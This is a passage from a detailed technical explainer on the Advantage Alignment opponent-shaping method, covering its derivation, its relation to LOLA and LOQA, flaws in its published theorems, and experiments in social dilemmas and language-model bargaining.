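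The exponential rule describes how the opponent chooses actions based on its current action values. Duque and colleagues need the other assumption because the agent influences the opponent by changing those values, which works only if the opponent then adjusts its behaviour to them.

### Deriving the formula

The starting point is the shaping term from LOQA, which credits the agent for making the opponent's helpful actions more likely:

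$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \log\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\beta\,Q^2(s,b)-\log Z(s).$$

The first step is to drop Z(s), the softmax denominator, or normaliser. The paper's main text calls this an approximation, but the appendix explains why it changes nothing on average. Z depends on the state but not on the actions taken there, and the agent's advantage averages to zero in every state, so their product also averages to zero, just as subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This holds only if the advantages are accurate, so errors in a learned critic can still introduce some bias.

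Dropping the whole denominator avoids the distortion that LOQA's shortcut introduces. With two actions b₁ and b₂, the average shaping term in Advantage Alignment is proportional to ∇Q²(b₁) − ∇Q²(b₂), as it is with the full softmax.

What remains is β𝔼[Σ γᵗA¹ₜ∇Q²(sₜ, bₜ)]. The second step expands the opponent's value into its reward now plus γ times its value from the next state onwards. The derivation treats the current reward as fixed, so only the later value depends on the agent's parameters. Its gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with the opponent's advantages in place of the agent's own:

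$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^2(s_{t+1})=\mathbb{E}\big[A^2_{t+1}z_{t+1}+\gamma A^2_{t+2}z_{t+2}+\cdots\big].$$

Following this gradient would make the agent more helpful to the opponent. As in LOQA, the agent estimates the gradient from the rest of the finished game.

Substituting this into the shaping term gives a double sum that pairs every advantage of the agent with every later advantage of the opponent. The third step swaps the order of the sums, so that everything multiplying the same score comes together:

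$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,z_t\Big].$$

This is the published Advantage Alignment formula. (Its powers of γ do not quite follow from the derivation, as explained below.) Adding it to the ordinary policy gradient is the same as replacing the agent's advantage with a modified one:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t .$$

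Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, interpret the new term in two parts. The product of A² and the score is roughly the direction the agent could move in to help the opponent. The sum of the agent's past advantages determines whether the agent moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Two steps ago the agent's advantage was +1, and on the last step it was −2. The discounted sum is 0.81 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.99. The agent now takes an action with an advantage of 0.5 for itself and 1.5 for the opponent. Its modified advantage is

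$$0.5+0.9\times(-0.99)\times1.5=0.5-1.34=-0.84 .$$

This action was good for both players. A naive learner would make it more likely, since it did better than average. The Advantage Alignment agent makes it less likely, because the agent had recently been doing badly and the action would have rewarded the opponent.

### Why the signs produce reciprocity

The shaping term can push an action's probability up or down, depending on two signs. The first version of the paper, which Duque and colleagues released in June 2024, named the four combinations:

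| Agent's past advantages | Opponent's present advantage | Effect on the action | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

The agent learns to help the opponent and avoid hurting it when the opponent has treated it well, and to withhold help and retaliate when the opponent has treated it badly. The opponent therefore gains more by treating the agent well.

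The 2024 version called the spiteful case counterintuitive, because it makes an action more likely "despite hurting both agents", and suggested that it works as a deterrent. The timing mostly resolves the puzzle, because the agent's negative advantages come from earlier steps and only the opponent's comes from the present one. The action may well benefit the agent now, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

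Two rounds of that game show the reciprocity emerging. Suppose both players choose at random, with the payoffs from the first section and the same γ and β as before. In the second round, the ordinary policy gradient lowers the agent's log-odds of cooperating by 0.25, whatever happened in the first. The opponent's advantage averages +1 when the agent cooperates and −1 when it defects, so the shaping term adds 0.405 times the agent's first-round advantage:

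| First round (own move, opponent's move) | Agent's first-round advantage | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| CD | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.61 | −0.86 |
| DC | +1.5 | −0.25 | +0.61 | +0.36 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

The total is 0.81 higher if the opponent cooperated, whichever move the agent made. If the agent's policy could respond only to the opponent's last move, it would start to learn tit-for-tat, becoming more likely to cooperate after the opponent cooperated (+0.16 on average) and less likely after the opponent defected (−0.66).

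The table also shows a weakness in the formula, which is that successful exploitation counts as good treatment, because the agent's advantage depends on its own move as well as the opponent's. As a result, the formula pushes the agent towards cooperation more strongly after it has exploited the opponent than after both have cooperated. At β = 1, the total after mutual cooperation is slightly negative, and it becomes positive only when β exceeds about 1.23.

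On the first move there are no past advantages, so the shaping term is zero. An agent can still learn to open with cooperation, but only through the ordinary policy gradient, once its opponent has begun to reward cooperation. In the last round, retaliating can't improve the agent's later rewards, but the shaping term still encourages it because the prospect of retaliation makes earlier defection less attractive to the opponent.

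### The algorithm and its PPO form

Each training iteration in Duque and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

1. Play a batch of games with the current policies.
2. Train two critics, one on the agent's rewards and one on the opponent's, by reducing their temporal-difference errors.
3. Use the critics to estimate both players' advantages at every step. The paper uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends estimates that rely on the critic after different numbers of real rewards.
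4. Update each policy with the ordinary policy gradient plus the shaping term.

Both players learn by the same rule, with the two advantages swapped. The policy update treats the computed advantages as constants, so the only derivative it needs is the score, which makes Advantage Alignment a first-order method. LOQA is also first-order, but it has to build a DiCE objective so that automatic differentiation can trace the agent's influence on the opponent's returns. Advantage Alignment accounts for this influence in the derivation, and its policy update takes little more computation than a naive learner's, apart from the second critic.

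The formula also fits easily into PPO, which limits the size of each policy update. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. Proximal Advantage Alignment maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\rho_t A^*_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^*_t\}\big],$$

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This is the standard PPO objective with A* in place of A¹. In the worked example, A* is −0.84, so PPO lowers the action's probability until ρ reaches 1 − ε, and then the action stops contributing to the gradient. Anyone with a working PPO program can therefore turn it into an opponent-shaping method by adding a critic for the other player and changing how it computes advantages.

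Duque and colleagues tried both the plain form and the PPO form in each of their larger games. The plain form did better in the Coin Game and the negotiation game described below, while the PPO form did better in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game with image observations.

### Loose ends in the formula

The paper is inconsistent about whether the sum over past advantages includes the agent's present advantage. In the latest text, the sum includes it (k ≤ t) in the formula for A* and in the appendix's formula for games with more than two players, but stops before t in the main shaping formula and the appendix's two-player formulas. In the version Duque and colleagues submitted to ICLR, the sum in A* also stops before t, and Piche and colleagues stop it there too, so the extra term is probably a misprint.

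The discounting is a more substantial problem. An advantage at step k carries a weight of γᵏ, and the opponent's advantage at a later step t carries a further γᵗ⁻ᵏ when measured from step k. Multiplying them gives γᵗ, whatever k is. The shaping term should therefore be

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,z_t\Big],$$

with no discount on the past. The formula in the 2024 version has exactly these weights. In the later derivation, the opponent's steps are numbered from the next state in one line and from the start of the game in the following one, but the power of γ stays the same. The final rearrangement then changes the powers again, so that recent treatment counts for more than early treatment. This may be a sensible design, but it does not follow from the two assumptions.

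The experiments used another version. According to the appendix, the implementation leaves the sum undiscounted and divides it by 1 + t instead of multiplying by γᵗ, which Duque and colleagues say works better in practice. The shaping term then depends roughly on the agent's average past advantage. In the last of 16 rounds, every earlier round gets the same weight of 1/16, or about 0.06. With γ = 0.9, the published formula gives 0.17 to the previous round and 0.04 to the first.

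These are the modified advantages that each version produces in the worked example, if the two past steps are the first two of the game:

| Version of the past sum | Modified advantage |
|---|---|
| Published formula, stopping before t | −0.84 |
| Published formula, running to k ≤ t | −0.16 |
| Undiscounted sum, as the derivation implies | −1.00 |
| Undiscounted sum divided by 1 + t | −0.12 |

The last value is rescaled to match the others, because this version keeps γᵗ on the agent's own advantage but removes it from the shaping term. All four versions discourage the action, but by very different amounts, so a value of β that suits one may not suit another. The published settings for the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game also list a separate discount factor of 0.9 for Advantage Alignment, but the formula that the appendix says was used contains none.

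The derivation also leaves out the effect of θ¹ on the opponent's current reward. Q²(s, b) averages that reward over the agent's simultaneous move, which depends on θ¹. This omission makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent's move changes the opponent's reward by the same amount whatever the opponent does. It could matter in Chicken, where driving straight is worth much more to the opponent if the agent is likely to swerve.

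### The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

Duque and colleagues first tested Advantage Alignment on 16-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The policies were recurrent networks that could remember the whole game, with γ = 0.9, β = 0.3 and batches of 2,048 games. Over 10 training runs, the agents' probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round closely resembled tit-for-tat. Because these probabilities depend only on the previous round, they don't show whether the agents used their longer memory. Each run took 50 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU. LOQA's runs took 15 minutes on the same kind of GPU, but they trained policies with only five numbers, so the times aren't a fair comparison.

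In the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, the paper compares Advantage Alignment with LOQA, POLA, M-FOS and three fixed strategies (always cooperate, always defect and random play). Ten trained agents of each kind played ten of every other kind, with 50 games of 16 steps per pairing. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the always-cooperate agent, and the always-defect agent could not exploit them. Their results were similar to LOQA's.

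So the Coin Game is evidence that simplifying the formula does little harm to play, but not that it improves it. Training with Advantage Alignment took 30 minutes on an A100 with batches of 512 games, while LOQA's quickest reported runs took 15 minutes with the same batch size and kind of GPU. The runs in the two papers differed in number of updates and level of performance reached, so these times don't show which method is faster.

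The league also tests only the finished policies, which stay fixed while they play. Its results show that training produces agents that reciprocate, but not how an opponent that is still learning would respond to them.

In the 2024 version, Duque and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by removing each of the four sign cases from the shaping term in turn. As expected from the interpretation of the signs, agents defected more without the cooperative or empathetic case and cooperated more without the vengeful or spiteful case. A designer can therefore make agents more lenient or more severe by removing cases.

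### The negotiation game

The negotiation game tests the claim that Advantage Alignment works with continuous actions. In the original version, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a set of items, each knows only its own values, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Duque and colleagues changed the rules so that both players know all the values, make their proposals at the same moment, and always receive something. For each item, an agent with value v that asks for p, when its opponent asks for p′, receives

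$$r=\frac{p\,v}{\max(5,\ p+p'\,)},$$

where each request can be any number from 0 to 5. An item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other.

With one item of each kind, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A greedy player asks for 5 of everything. A cooperative one asks for 5 of the item it values more and, in the simplest case, nothing of the other. The total payoffs, with the agent's own first, are:

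| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| **Agent is greedy** | 5.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

The agents see the previous round's proposals, so they can reciprocate. Each policy outputs the centre of a bell curve, draws a number from it and converts that number to a request between 0 and 5. The agent can compute the log-probability of its own request and hence its score. It never has to sum or integrate over the opponent's possible requests, the step that prevents LOQA from being used here.

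Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with two kinds of PPO agent, using 10 training runs of each. Ordinary PPO agents, trained on their own rewards, learned to ask for as much of everything as possible, so they did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well together but never learned to retaliate, so ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and protected themselves against a player that was always greedy. In a sample game, they began greedily and became more cooperative over the following rounds.

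Reward-sharing and Advantage Alignment both give the agent a reason to help the other player. Training on the sum of rewards adds the opponent's advantage to the agent's own with a fixed positive weight, so the agent learns to help whatever the opponent has done. In Advantage Alignment, the weight is positive when the opponent has treated the agent well and negative when it has treated the agent badly, so the agent can learn to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit.

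Two features of the experiment weaken the result. First, the game is a mild test of resistance to exploitation. Against a constantly greedy player, an agent that always cooperates averages 0.25 and one that is always greedy averages 0.30, so an agent loses little by failing to retaliate. Second, training was unstable. Duque and colleagues could not use the policies from the end of training, so they chose the saved version from each run that had achieved the best return. The results therefore show that training can reach reciprocal policies in this game, but they don't show that it reliably keeps them. Duque and colleagues saw the instability when the agents' requests bunched around the maximum of 5, but they were not certain of the cause.

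### What the method still requires

Like LOQA, Advantage Alignment needs a critic for the opponent's rewards, but not the opponent's parameters or learning rate. Duque and colleagues made the values public in the negotiation game because an agent with access to the opponent's value function would otherwise have an unfair edge over the PPO agents. Piche and colleagues point out that the critic is needed only during training. The finished policy acts on its own observations and does not see anyone else's rewards.

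Self-play gives each agent access to its opponent's rewards, as it did for LOQA. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, the agents also trained against a buffer of their own earlier versions. An agent training against unfamiliar opponents would have to infer their rewards from their actions, which none of these experiments tested.

The method also requires choosing β. In the derivation, β describes how sharply the opponent responds to its own action values, but the experiments treat it as an adjustable weight on the shaping term. They set it to 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3.0 in the negotiation game. Reward scale may explain part of the difference. Doubling every payoff doubles the agent's own advantage but quadruples the product of two advantages, so β has to be halved to keep the same balance.

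Piche and colleagues tested the importance of this term when they applied the method to language models. When they set β to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward fell from 2.96 to 1.0 and every run ended in greedy play, even though the agents still trained against a buffer of their earlier versions. Removing the buffer but keeping the shaping term lowered the reward only to 2.84. Even with the shaping term, 2 of their 8 main runs ended in greedy play.

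## Does Advantage Alignment compute what LOLA computes?

Duque and colleagues also claim that LOLA (Theorem 1) and LOQA (Theorem 2) "implicitly perform Advantage Alignment through different mechanisms". If that were so, Advantage Alignment would be a low-compute way to get an update that people already understood. In Theorem 3, they state that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria.

Theorem 2 holds, though the paper understates the difference it leaves. The proof of Theorem 1 fails, but a weaker result is true for simple policies. Theorem 3 is false for equilibria in which the players randomise. The numerical checks, the corrected LOLA formula and the counterexample below are not in the paper.

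### LOQA: the same products with different weights

LOQA's shortcut for differentiating the softmax introduces a factor that Advantage Alignment lacks, one minus the modelled probability of the opponent's action. The rest of the derivation is the same for both methods, so LOQA's shaping term is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k)\big)A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,z_t\Big].$$

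The proof is a single substitution, and it is correct for LOQA as Aghajohari and colleagues implemented it. It repeats the error in the powers of γ described in the previous section, but the error affects both methods equally.

The two terms differ by a separate factor for every past round, and together these factors can reverse the direction of the update. Duque and colleagues describe the terms as "differing only by a scalar term", which wrongly suggests a single constant that a change of learning rate could absorb.

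Suppose the agent gains 2 points whenever the opponent cooperates, and the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9, as the model predicts. Counting only the effect of the opponent's move, cooperation has an advantage of +0.2 for the agent and defection has −1.8. Over ten typical rounds, with nine cooperations and one defection, the sums without discounting are:

| Method | Nine cooperations | One defection | Total |
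|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 9 × 0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| LOQA | 9 × 0.1 × 0.2 | −0.9 × 1.8 | −1.44 |

Advantage Alignment counts this opponent's record as neutral because the opponent behaved exactly as expected. LOQA counts the same record as bad treatment, so its shaping term discourages actions that help this opponent. If the opponent instead cooperates with probability 0.1, LOQA's total for ten typical rounds is +1.44, so LOQA counts defecting nine times out of ten as good treatment. The two methods agree up to a constant only when the opponent is equally likely to take either action.

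### What the LOLA theorem states

According to Theorem 1, LOLA's shaping term equals

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}d_{k-t}\,\gamma^{k-t}A^1_k\,A^2_{k-t}\Big)z_t\Big],$$

where β is the naive learner's step size and d measures how often play reaches a given state and pair of actions. Duque and colleagues call this similar to their own formula, but it pairs different rounds. Advantage Alignment multiplies the agent's past advantages by the opponent's present one. Here the agent's advantage comes from the present round or a later one, and the opponent's comes from round k − t. For an action in round 3, the formula multiplies the agent's advantage in round 3 by the opponent's in round 0, the agent's in round 4 by the opponent's in round 1, and so on.

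An advantage averages to zero whatever happened earlier in the game, so any product whose latest factor is the agent's advantage also averages to zero. This eliminates most of these products. For any action after the opening round, the only one left is the agent's present advantage times the opponent's advantage in the opening round. If the theorem were right, a LOLA agent's update for its tenth move would depend on the first round but not on the eight rounds in between, which can't be how LOLA learns tit-for-tat.

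### Where the proof goes wrong

The first mistake in Duque and colleagues' proof is that it expands the wrong term. Foerster and colleagues kept LOLA's shaping term and dropped the look-ahead term, but the proof in the latest version of the Advantage Alignment paper does the reverse. This gives the update of LookAhead, whose agents mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the proof used the correct term but ended with a product of two separate averages, which is not a formula like Advantage Alignment's.

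The proof also assumes that the opponent's scores for all pairs of states and actions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. No policy has this property. The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so the scores in that state, weighted by those probabilities, add up to zero, which is impossible for orthonormal vectors.

A lemma in the same appendix shows that, under the orthonormality assumption, a small gradient step changes an action's probability in proportion to the action's advantage times the square of its probability. This is a problem because the probabilities may then no longer add up to 1. For example, suppose a state has two actions, and the first has probability 0.8 and is worth 1 point more than the second. Their advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, so under the lemma the first probability rises at a rate of 0.128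 and the second falls at a rate of 0.032, which makes their sum exceed 1.

The third mistake is in the algebra. To rearrange the two sums of scores in the estimate of the mixed second derivative, Duque and colleagues use the identity

$$\sum_t c_t\Big(\sum_{k\le t}a_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}b_l\Big)=\sum_{S}\sum_{k\le S}a_k\,b_{S-k}\sum_{t\ge S}c_t ,$$

which is legible in the version they submitted to ICLR and false. Two rounds are enough to check it. The left side is c₀a₀b₀ + c₁(a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), which has five products when multiplied out. The right side has only four of them, because c₁a₁b₁ is missing. The earlier version of the proof made the opposite mistake and counted c₁a₀b₀ twice.

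The error grows with the length of the game. For the reward in the last of 16 rounds, the identity keeps 136 of the 256 pairs of scores. From the third round onwards, the missing pairs include the opponent's last move and the agent's immediate reply to it, the link that makes tit-for-tat work.

Finally, the proof replaces returns with advantages in products where this changes the average. Subtracting a state's average return leaves a product's average unchanged only if the product also contains a score from that state. In most of the products here, both scores come from earlier rounds, so the subtraction removes a nonzero part of the average. This is why so much of the final formula averages to zero.

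### Redoing the expansion

A correct version is possible for an opponent that has two actions and stores one number per state, the log-odds p/(1 − p) on a logarithmic scale, where p is the probability of the first action. The agent's own policy can take any form. Three quantities are needed:

- **Ā¹** is the agent's advantage from the opponent's action alone, averaged over what the agent itself might have done in that round.
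- **d(s)** is the expected number of visits to state s, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ.
- **w** is p(1 − p) times d(s).

The shaping term multiplies the mixed second derivative of V² by the vector ∇θ²V¹. In the estimator that Foerster and colleagues derived, the opponent's parameters enter only through the opponent's scores, so we only need to multiply each score by ∇θ²V¹. If the opponent's first action is worth Δ more to the agent than its second, the entry of ∇θ²V¹ for a state is d(s)p(1 − p)Δ. When the opponent takes the first action, its score for that state is 1 − p and Ā¹ is (1 − p)Δ. When it takes the second, its score is −p and Ā¹ is −pΔ. In both cases the product is wĀ¹, where w = d(s)p(1 − p).

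Each of the opponent's rewards now has two multipliers: the sum of the agent's scores up to that round, and the sum of wĀ¹ up to that round. Take one score, from round l, and one value of wĀ¹, from round m. They jointly multiply all the opponent's rewards from the later of the two rounds onwards. On average these rewards equal the opponent's action value in that later round, and subtracting the average return from the state turns it into an advantage. The subtraction is legitimate here, because in the later round either the score or Ā¹ averages to zero. Collecting everything that multiplies the same score gives

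$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l z_l\Big(\underbrace{\gamma^l A^2_l\sum_{m\le l}w_m\bar A^1_m}_{\text{reply part}}+\underbrace{\sum_{m>l}\gamma^m w_m\bar A^1_m A^2_m}_{\text{practice part}}\Big)\Big].$$

The two parts correspond to two ways of influencing a naive learner. How fast the opponent learns an action in a given state depends on how much it gains from the action and how often it visits that state. The agent changes the gain through its replies after the action (the reply part), and the number of visits by steering the game toward or away from that state beforehand (the practice part).

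Like Advantage Alignment, the reply part multiplies the sum of how well the opponent has treated the agent by how much the agent's present action helps the opponent. Advantage Alignment has no counterpart to the practice part. Suppose an undecided opponent (p = ½) gains 1 point by cooperating in state X and loses 1 point by cooperating in state Y, while its cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent in both. The product Ā¹A² averages +0.5 in X and −0.5 in Y. A LOLA agent therefore has a reason to steer the game towards X, where the opponent will learn to cooperate, and away from Y, where it will learn to defect. The opponent model in Advantage Alignment depends only on action values, so the amount of practice does not affect it.

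### How the reply part differs from Advantage Alignment

LOLA weights past rounds by w, which is smaller when the opponent was nearly certain to take a particular action, because a gradient step barely changes a nearly deterministic policy. If the opponent took its action with probability p = 0.95, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, about a fifth of its value at p = ½. LOLA also gives more weight to states that come up often. For a given state, the weight doesn't depend on how long ago the round took place, whereas the published Advantage Alignment formula gives recent rounds more weight.

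Unlike Advantage Alignment, LOLA also includes the present round in the sum, so it accounts for the agent's effect on the opponent's current reward.

The more interesting difference is that LOLA uses Ā¹ where Advantage Alignment uses A¹. In the prisoner's dilemma with random play, these are the values after one round:

| Round (own move, opponent's move) | A¹ | Ā¹ |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +1 |
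| CD | −1.5 | −1 |
| DC | +1.5 | +1 |
| DD | −0.5 | −1 |

With Ā¹, only the opponent's move counts, so LOLA doesn't share Advantage Alignment's weakness of counting successful exploitation as good treatment.

That weakness comes from one step in Duque and colleagues' derivation. Their two assumptions, followed strictly, lead to Ā¹, as in LOLA. The opponent's action value is an average over the agent's simultaneous move, so its gradient is the same whichever move the agent made. Multiplying that gradient by A¹ and averaging over the agent's move would leave Ā¹ as the multiplier. But Duque and colleagues estimate the gradient from the rest of the same game, which followed from the move the agent actually made, and keep A¹ as the multiplier. An agent with a critic for joint actions could compute Ā¹ by averaging over its own possible moves.

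This all applies to policies stored as tables. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many states, so what the opponent learns in one state also changes its behaviour in others. LOLA's shaping term then contains products of terms from different states, which the formula above doesn't have, and how closely the shaping term resembles Advantage Alignment depends on the network.

### Are Nash equilibria preserved?

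According to Theorem 3, the Advantage Alignment term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so players who reach one will stay there. The proof relies on a lemma that is true if it is read to mean that a player at an equilibrium has zero advantage from any action it uses. If the player uses several actions in some state, they must all be worth the same to it, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones.

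The Advantage Alignment formula instead uses the advantage given both players' actions. At an equilibrium, the opponent can't gain by changing its own action, but the agent's action can still help or hurt the opponent, and the shaping term measures this effect.

A repeated game of Chicken provides a counterexample. This version is milder than the one in the COLA section. C means swerving and D means driving straight:

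| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent drives straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players swerve or drive straight with equal probability after every history. Either action earns 2 on average, and a player's choice doesn't affect how the other plays later. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the naive gradient is zero in every state.

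The joint advantages are not zero. The agent's are +1 after CC, −1 after CD, +2 after DC and −2 after DD. The opponent gets 3.5 on average when the agent swerves and 0.5 when it drives straight, so the agent's swerving is worth +1.5 to the opponent and its driving straight −1.5. The table shows the resulting push on the agent's log-odds of swerving in the second round, with γ = 0.9 and with β and the look-ahead rate both set to 1. The players' policies have a separate entry for each history:

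| First round (own move, opponent's move) | Naive gradient | Advantage Alignment | LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | +0.61 | +0.26 |
| CD | 0 | −0.61 | −0.30 |
| DC | 0 | +1.22 | +0.26 |
| DD | 0 | −1.22 | −0.30 |

Both methods move the agent away from the equilibrium and towards reciprocity, making it more likely to swerve if the opponent swerved and less likely if the opponent drove straight. The LOLA figures depend only on the opponent's first move, while the Advantage Alignment figures are twice as large when the agent drove straight as when it swerved. LOLA's two values differ slightly in size because the present-round term slightly favours driving straight, since that makes it less rewarding for the opponent to do the same. Differentiating the returns of the two-round game directly gives the same LOLA figures as the corrected formula.

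The practice part of LOLA, which Advantage Alignment lacks, is zero at a Nash equilibrium. It depends on what the opponent gains from its own actions, and at an equilibrium that gain is zero in every state the players reach. The part that the two methods share is generally not zero there.

Theorem 3 does hold when neither player randomises. The players then have only one possible pair of actions in each state they reach, so its value equals the average and every advantage is zero. Permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is such an equilibrium, and Advantage Alignment agents that defected with certainty would never leave it. A neural network with a softmax output always gives every action some probability, but the example shows that preserving equilibria isn't always desirable. In Chicken, too, the players earn 2 each at the random equilibrium but would earn 3 each if they both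 swerved.

Theorems 1 and 3 are also hard to reconcile. LOLA moves players away from the Nash equilibria of the Tandem game, so a method that always applied LOLA's update could not preserve every equilibrium.

### What remains of the equivalence

All three methods do multiply a measure of how the opponent has treated the agent by how much the agent's present action helps the opponent. What differs is how they add up the past:

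| Method | Measure of past treatment | Weight on a past round | Influence on the opponent's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, two-action tables | Ā¹ | p(1 − p) times discounted visits | Yes |
| LOQA as implemented | A¹ | One minus the modelled probability, times a discount for age | No |
| Advantage Alignment as published | A¹ | A discount for age | No |

Theorem 1 covers only the original LOLA update, although Duque and colleagues extend their claim to LOLA "and its variations". Stable Opponent Shaping and POLA use different updates, so each would need its own proof.

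The experimental results for Advantage Alignment don't depend on these theorems, because agents that learn to reciprocate do so whether or not their update matches LOLA's. But since the proofs fail, we can't assume that results for one method hold for the other. LOLA's behaviour in a new game doesn't reliably predict Advantage Alignment's, especially where the agent can choose which situations its opponent learns from.

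## Advantage Alignment in large environments and language models

Advantage Alignment's policy update takes little more computation than a naive learner's, so it should be usable on much larger problems than the Coin Game. Researchers have tried it on a seven-player harvesting game with image observations, on bargaining between language models, and on a simulated economy under climate risk. All three studies come from overlapping groups at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, so they are not independent replications. None of them ran another opponent-shaping method in its large environment, so they can show that Advantage Alignment works at this scale but not that it works better than other such methods.

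### The formula for many players

With more than two players, each opponent adds its own shaping term, and all of these terms share one factor, the sum of the agent's past advantages. Duque and colleagues therefore replace the advantage of agent i with

$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t ,$$

where j runs over all the other players.

As with two players, the agent learns to withhold help when it has been doing badly, but the formula does not depend on which opponent was responsible. Suppose one of six opponents has taken apples the agent expected to get, so that the sum of the agent's past advantages is −1. The agent then takes an action that is worth 0.2 to each of the other five, for a total of 1, and nothing to the one that took the apples. At β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9 × (−1) × 1 = −0.9, so the agent learns to withhold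 help from five players who did it no harm. To avoid this, it would have to estimate separately how each opponent's actions had affected it.

The shaping term also grows with the number of players. An action that gives 1 point to each of six opponents counts six times as much as one that gives 1 point to a single opponent, so a value of β that suits a two-player game may be too high for seven players.

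### Commons Harvest Open

Commons Harvest Open is part of Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of multi-agent games that Agapiou and colleagues released in 2023. Seven agents pick apples from six bushes and get 1 point per apple. An eaten apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain near it, and never grows back if none remain. Each agent does best in the short run by eating quickly, but if they all eat quickly, the bushes die. Each agent sees only the area around itself, as raw pixels, and can "zap" other agents.

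Duque and colleagues used the PPO form of Advantage Alignment. A small image-processing network passed each frame to a transformer, which combined it with recent frames (30 according to the main text, 15 according to the appendix). In each training game, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions from a buffer. The experiments took 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S GPU.

For the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters, which eat greedily. The score uses R, the average return of the five copies:

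$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{exploiter}}-R_{\text{random}}} .$$

A random agent scores 0, and a reference agent trained for a billion steps scores 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.78 and 1.48 in the two test scenarios, for an average of 1.63, while the best baseline averaged 0.94. A score of 1 is not the maximum, so 1.63 doesn't show how close the agents came to the best possible harvest. The score also excludes the apples that the two exploiters ate. The reference point is somewhat uncertain, because the published comparison lists the exploiter among the agents but contains no score of exactly 1.

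The bigger limitation is that Duque and colleagues trained 10 agents and reported only the best, following the rules of the Melting Pot contest. They evaluated this agent 100 times, so its score is precise. The result shows that Advantage Alignment can find a very good policy here, but not how often it does. For example, if the scores of the 10 runs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the best would on average be about 0.6 above the mean, and a typical run would score about 1.0.

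They also varied β, again choosing the best of 10 runs for each value:

| β | What the agents learned | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | To eat apples as fast as possible | Greedy play in most runs |
| 1 | To guard a bush, zap intruders and eat with moderate restraint | Best evaluation score |
| 2 | To move between bushes on set paths and leave some apples on each | Highest return for the group, but open to exploitation |

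Territorial agents therefore achieved the 1.63. An agent that keeps others away from a bush can leave apples on it without losing them. This protects the apples, but it differs from the reciprocity of tit-for-tat. The agents that shared the bushes did best as a group but poorly in the evaluation, where two of the seven players were greedy.

### Bargaining between language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to language models. They considered LOLA impractical for models this large because the computation it needs is "quadratic in the number of parameters". Hessian-vector products avoid this quadratic growth, as explained earlier, but a LOLA agent would still have to backpropagate through an imagined learning step of a model with billions of parameters.

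They used three two-player games, each lasting 10 rounds. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, each worth either 1 or 10 to a player. Both players know all the values, and the items are shared out by the same rule as in the negotiation game in the Advantage Alignment section.

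The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide 10 coins, and each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so they must talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message before both make their proposals. The game then reveals the hands, so a player can respond to a lie in later rounds. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 each per round. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, they average 50.

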